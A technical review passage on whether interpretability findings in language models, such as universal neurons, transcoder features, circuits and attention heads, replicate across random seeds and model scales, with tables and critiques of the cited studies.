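Most of the gates and circuits described so far come from a single trained model. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and the random order of its training text. If another seed produces a different circuit, researchers have to explain each new model from scratch.

Several things could recur, and some require much more evidence than others:

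| What may recur | What one would have to show |
|---|---|
| An individual neuron | A neuron in the other model responds to the same text |
| A learned feature | A second transcoder has a feature that reads and writes nearly the same directions |
| The mix of neuron types | Layers at similar depths have similar proportions of each type |
| A whole circuit | Matched neurons have the same connections and the same effects when ablated |
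| The algorithm | Both models take the same steps, whichever components they use |

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that large models trained with different seeds come to predict more similarly late in training, while small ones never do. But two models can agree on the next token and still compute it differently, so similar predictions don't guarantee shared circuits.

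Researchers use "across seeds" to mean retraining the model, retraining a transcoder on the same model, or searching the same model again with different examples. Only retraining the model shows whether another model would learn the same circuit.

### Matching neurons by what they respond to

A neuron's number is only its position in the weight matrices. Swapping two neurons in a block, along with their reading and writing weights, doesn't change the block's output. Training doesn't favour any particular order, so neuron 2123 in one model has no special relationship with neuron 2123 in another.

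Gurnee and colleagues therefore matched neurons by their activations. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, then correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. For two medium-sized models, this takes about 9.7 billion correlations. The highest of so many will be above zero even when a neuron has no real counterpart, so they subtracted a baseline:

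$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{i,j}-\max_j\bar\rho^{m}_{i,j}\Big)$$

$M$ is the set of four other models, and $\rho^m_{i,j}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. $\bar\rho$ is the same correlation after a random rotation replaces each neuron of model $m$ with a mixture of all the neurons in its layer. The mixtures carry essentially the same information as the neurons, so if neuron $i$ matches a mixture as well as it matches any neuron, it has no particular counterpart. If a neuron's highest correlation in each model averages 0.80 with neurons and 0.25 with mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this score is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled.

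### Few neurons in GPT-2 are universal

In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. These differences can't be due only to larger models having fewer universal neurons, one explanation Gurnee and colleagues consider, because Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 Small.

If a neuron had a close match in one model, it usually had one in all of them. On average, its best correlation in the most similar model was only 0.05 higher than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

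Many universal neurons are easy to interpret. Some respond to a single letter of the alphabet, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. Universal neurons typically have long weight vectors and are usually off but occasionally activate strongly, which is roughly how an implicit gate would behave. However, the score may favour such neurons. A mixture of thousands of neurons varies fairly smoothly, so it can't closely track a neuron that is inactive on most text, and that neuron's baseline will be low.

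The count of universal neurons includes near-duplicates, because several neurons in one model can match the same neuron in another. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. There are therefore fewer distinct universal functions than universal neurons.

Two models can compute the same things even if they have a low share of universal neurons, because they can represent the same information along different directions. Gurnee and colleagues treat the low share as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for most behaviours, but a neuron can be useful for explaining one model even if no other model has it. For example, the small neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B would still help explain that model if a second Llama had different neurons.

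The mix of neuron types is much more reproducible. Gurnee and colleagues used the down weights to identify neurons that raise the scores of a related set of tokens and neurons that lower them. In all five medium-sized models, the score-raising neurons become more common from about the middle onwards, and the score-lowering ones take over in the final layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters have largely the same pattern. (The cosines of the twelve gated models also change with depth in a consistent way, though they measure a different property.)

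### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same score to five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. They judged universality separately for each pair of models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
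|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The choice of threshold matters far more than the amount of training. Most of the universal neurons were already present at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the experiment can't show when they first appeared.

More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints, and over 90% did in the last two layers. Neurons can be tracked by number because each keeps the same number throughout a training run. But the test only checks whether a neuron still has a close match in the other model at the same checkpoint. A neuron could pass even if it now responds to something different, as long as its match had changed in the same way. Correlating each neuron's activations with its own activations at earlier checkpoints would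 show whether its responses had changed.

The most surprising result is that ablating all the universal neurons by setting them to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had little effect. If that is right, one could delete about 95% of a model's feed-forward neurons and barely change its predictions.

This is hard to believe because Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the most active neurons at each position in Gemma 3 4B, and the pruned blocks still performed badly until they trained a correction. A fixed 5% of neurons, chosen because they resemble neurons in another model, should do worse than a set chosen separately for each token. Universal neurons are also off more often than other neurons, so zeroing the non-universal ones should disturb the residual stream at far more positions.

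Nandan and colleagues present these results only in graphs. They describe the ablation as zeroing the neurons' "MLP outputs", which could mean either the neurons' activations or entries of the block's output, and these are quite different ablations. Measuring the perplexity of a model that keeps only its universal neurons would show whether the other 95% matter.

Even if the result holds up, it wouldn't show that being universal makes a neuron important. Nandan and colleagues don't describe a comparison with removing random sets of neurons of the same size. Universal neurons have unusually long weight vectors, so a fair control would match the sets for weight length and firing rate as well as layer. Matching by layer is especially important because removing universal neurons from the first layer did by far the most damage. The first feed-forward block can be critical for reasons unrelated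 to universality. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, replacing that block with a linear surrogate multiplied perplexity by about six.

### Looking for N2123 under its old number

Balogh tested whether GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large also contain the N2123 group, which consists of one rarely firing neuron and the seven usually-on neurons that oppose it. The test used the same eight neuron numbers in the larger models. Even if Medium has a counterpart of N2123 in the layer tested, the chance that it has the same number is 1 in 4,096.

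Unsurprisingly, the neurons with those numbers behave differently in the larger models. The seven fire on about 7% of tokens on average, compared with 74.5% in GPT-2 Small. In Medium, neuron 2123 fires on about 2% of tokens, however many of the seven are active. Balogh reports a mild version of the original gradient in Large, but the direction is reversed, with neuron 2123 firing more often as more of the seven fire, from 1.6% when none do to 10.1% when three do.

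The choice of layers is also a problem. Balogh used layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, although the group in GPT-2 Small is in the last layer. For GPT-2 Large, the main text refers to layer 11, but the appendix refers to layer 35.

Balogh concludes that the clean pattern does not replicate at larger scales, and suggests that small models may need sharp switches because they have fewer neurons. In the appendix, Balogh acknowledges that the neurons tested in the larger models are different neurons with different weights, and leaves a proper search to future work. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether larger models have such a group of neurons, or about whether small models need sharp switches because of their size.

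A proper test would go roughly as follows:

1. Repeat the original search in the last layer of each model, selecting neurons by how their firing rates change with the nonlinear residual.
2. Separately, look for counterparts by activation. GPT-2 models of all sizes divide text into the same tokens, so one can correlate each of the eight neurons with every neuron in another model and subtract the rotated baseline.
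3. On new text, check whether the counterpart of N2123 fires mainly when the counterparts of the seven are silent. Compare the result with the best group that the same search finds after randomising the last block.
4. Ablate the counterpart of N2123 and measure the entropy of the predictions as well as perplexity.

The five retrained GPT-2 Small models are the best ones to check first, since they have the same size and architecture as the original. If the group is missing from them, its absence from GPT-2 Medium would not be evidence of an effect of scale.

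Part of the group probably recurs. N2123 is an entropy neuron, and Gurnee and colleagues found entropy neurons in their retrained small and medium-sized models. The one in the medium-sized model was in the last layer, far from where Balogh looked. In both models they also found a second neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the predictions more confident. The entropy neuron's weights can't show whether seven usually-on neurons oppose it in these models.

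### Retraining the transcoder

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the first. They then counted how many recurring features were neuron features, which closely match one of the block's neurons. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

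| Transcoder width | Recurring features | Share that are neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 74% | 94% | 6% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 5% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

At every width, neuron features are much more likely than others to recur across seeds. Other features also recur, so Shabalin and Piotrowski overstate the result when they write that only neuron features do. At the smallest width, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features are neuron features, which leaves about 2,200 others. At the largest, 10,500 of 22,000 are neuron features, and the other 11,500 or so make up more than half.

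But they fire rarely. In the widest transcoder, recurring features supply 13.7% of all activations, and neuron features account for 10.5 percentage points of that. Neuron features therefore still make up most of the recurring activity on typical text.

How the transcoders were trained also affects the result. In a pair of these TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the median feature that matched no neuron still had a cosine of 0.48 with its random starting direction. Two seeds start such a feature in different directions, and training only partly changes them, so its failure to recur may reflect the training more than it reflects Gemma. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that JumpReLU transcoders have a substantial number of recurring features that aren't neuron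 features, but they did not study these features.

Both transcoders in each pair are also trained to imitate the same block. If this training tends to copy the block's neurons, the copies will recur in both transcoders. A retrained Gemma could have different neurons, and its transcoders would then have different neuron features.

### Searching the same model again

The circuit found in a model can also change without retraining. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that a common attribution method finds substantially different circuits between runs of the method, even with the same examples.

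*CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. When the circuits were rebuilt from new examples, the average Jaccard overlap between their connections was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.58 share about 73% of their connections. The steering vectors built from these circuits were still very similar, with cosines of 0.90 and 0.97 between draws. Each vector averages over many features, so replacing some of them makes little difference. An intervention can therefore work reliably even if the circuit diagram behind it changes.

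Other searches are more consistent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between circuits found with three seeds and different subsets of examples. The appendix calls these runs "random initializations", but the seeds apply to the search, so the result doesn't show that a retrained model would have the same circuit. *Certified Circuits* repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the examples. Across 40 seeds, even the least stable classes of images had overlaps above 0.95. Repeating the search removes most of its randomness, but a circuit found consistently can still be wrong.

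Neurons seem to be less consistent than these figures suggest. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) traced how protein language models fill in a hidden amino acid when a segment of the protein occurs twice. In ESM-3, about 3% of the neurons in each feed-forward block of the circuit were enough for most of the circuit's performance. Repeated searches consistently selected 3,394 neurons, or 1.7% of all the neurons in the model. Very roughly, then, a little over half of the neurons found in one search would reliably appear in the next. Pomerants and colleagues sensibly interpret only the consistent ones.

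Pomerants and colleagues also compared ESM-3 with another protein model, ESM-C. The two models use the same algorithm, but with somewhat different components. Both first gather information about nearby positions and types of amino acid, then use attention to find the matching position in the other copy, and finally refine the prediction with feed-forward neurons. Only ESM-3 uses neurons that respond to the protein's local folding, which they relate to differences in the models' training and data.

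### Larger models may rely on different neurons

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for neurons that track who did something (the agent) or when it happened. They searched each model separately, which avoids the problem with N2123. They trained a small output layer to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", then zeroed the selected neurons without further training. The table gives the resulting change in F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, in percentage points.

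| Model | Agent neurons zeroed | Time neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 | not given |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 | not given |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Agent neurons matter a great deal in GPT-2 Small but hardly at all in GPT-2 Medium, while the reverse is true of time neurons. Zeroing random neurons changed the scores by less than half a point. Someone who used a circuit found in the smaller model to explain the larger one could therefore draw the wrong conclusions.

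Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the change in agent neurons to scale, but GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M differ by eight points despite being similar in size. The models also differ in training data and architecture. None was retrained for this experiment, so the repeated runs show that the measurement is stable in one copy of each model, but not whether a retrained copy would give the same result.

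They also suggest that agent neurons begin to interfere with the task in larger models. Their main evidence is a 14.4-point gain in a model they trained themselves, from a single run that included fine-tuning after the ablation. The effect was close to zero in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M, with no clear sign of interference. Redundancy among neurons could explain this.

### Attention changes between runs too

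Feed-forward circuits depend on attention to bring information from other positions, so they may differ between models because the attention heads do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how much heads differ between training runs by training 50 copies of each smaller architecture and five of each 12-layer one. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged these similarities.

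In an eight-layer model, average similarity fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models, and similarity fell sharply as prompts got longer. The attention-switching neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied acts on a head in layer 5 of a 24-layer model. Finding its counterpart in another run would require matching the head as well as the neuron.

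Bali and colleagues did not subtract a baseline like the one for neurons, which makes the dip harder to interpret. They found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer more than heads in middle layers do. A head that resembles many others will easily match some head in the other model, even if none is its specific counterpart. They also conclude that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured its similarity differently, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale.

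Training choices also affect recurrence. Switching to AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads more similar across copies of the deeper models while barely changing perplexity. Models with similar perplexity can therefore differ in how reproducible their components are.

The design of the feed-forward block also changes what attention learns. Smithline and Mascioli (*Sparsity Moves Computation*, 2026) trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers, with five seeds for each kind of block. All versions learned the task. With the feed-forward output removed, models with an ordinary block got 12% of digits right and gated models got 10%, both close to chance. Mixture-of-experts models still got 44%, so their attention layers had learned to do much of the computation.

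This shift occurred even when the router couldn't learn which expert to use. With the router frozen at its random starting weights, the figure was 49%. An ordinary block as narrow as one expert gave 24%, so having fewer neurons available for each token explains about a third of the difference. The rest seems to come from dividing tokens among experts. These are tiny models on a simple task, but the result suggests that a circuit from a dense model may not have a counterpart in a mixture-of-experts model.

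### Recurrence in gated models

There is much less evidence on individual gated neurons. Smithline and Mascioli also trained models to add two numbers modulo 113, a task that small transformers solve by representing numbers as waves. On average, a single frequency accounted for 0.34 of each neuron's variation in ordinary blocks and 0.17 in gated ones, though both kinds of model solved the task. In the gated models, the wave structure was still present in combinations of neurons.

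If this holds more generally, two gated models could share an algorithm but have few matching neurons. However, the averages varied by 0.12 to 0.13 between seeds, so with five seeds the difference is only about twice its standard error. Real gated models also don't always spread such structure across many neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, much of addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, and these neurons are organised by frequency.

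The studies by Gurnee and Nandan and their colleagues both used GELU models, and their matching procedure needs to change to work for SwiGLU. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly arbitrary, so two neurons that do exactly the same thing could have a correlation of −1. Taking the absolute value would fix this, but it would still treat each neuron as one unit, when its positive and negative activations may have unrelated meanings and could have counterparts in different neurons. It would be better to split every neuron by sign and match the halves separately. One can compare gate readings directly, since the sign of the gate weight isn't arbitrary.

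Matching a whole circuit requires comparing the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. Down weights from separately trained models aren't comparable, because the axes of their residual streams have no fixed relationship, but their effects on token scores are comparable if the models share a vocabulary. After matching the neurons by activation and by effect, one would check whether the connections between them have the same signs and similar strengths. For connections into a gated neuron, one would compare the contributions through the gate and through the up reading separately, because two circuits could have the same total connection strengths even if a neuron opens a gate in one model and only changes the up reading in the other.
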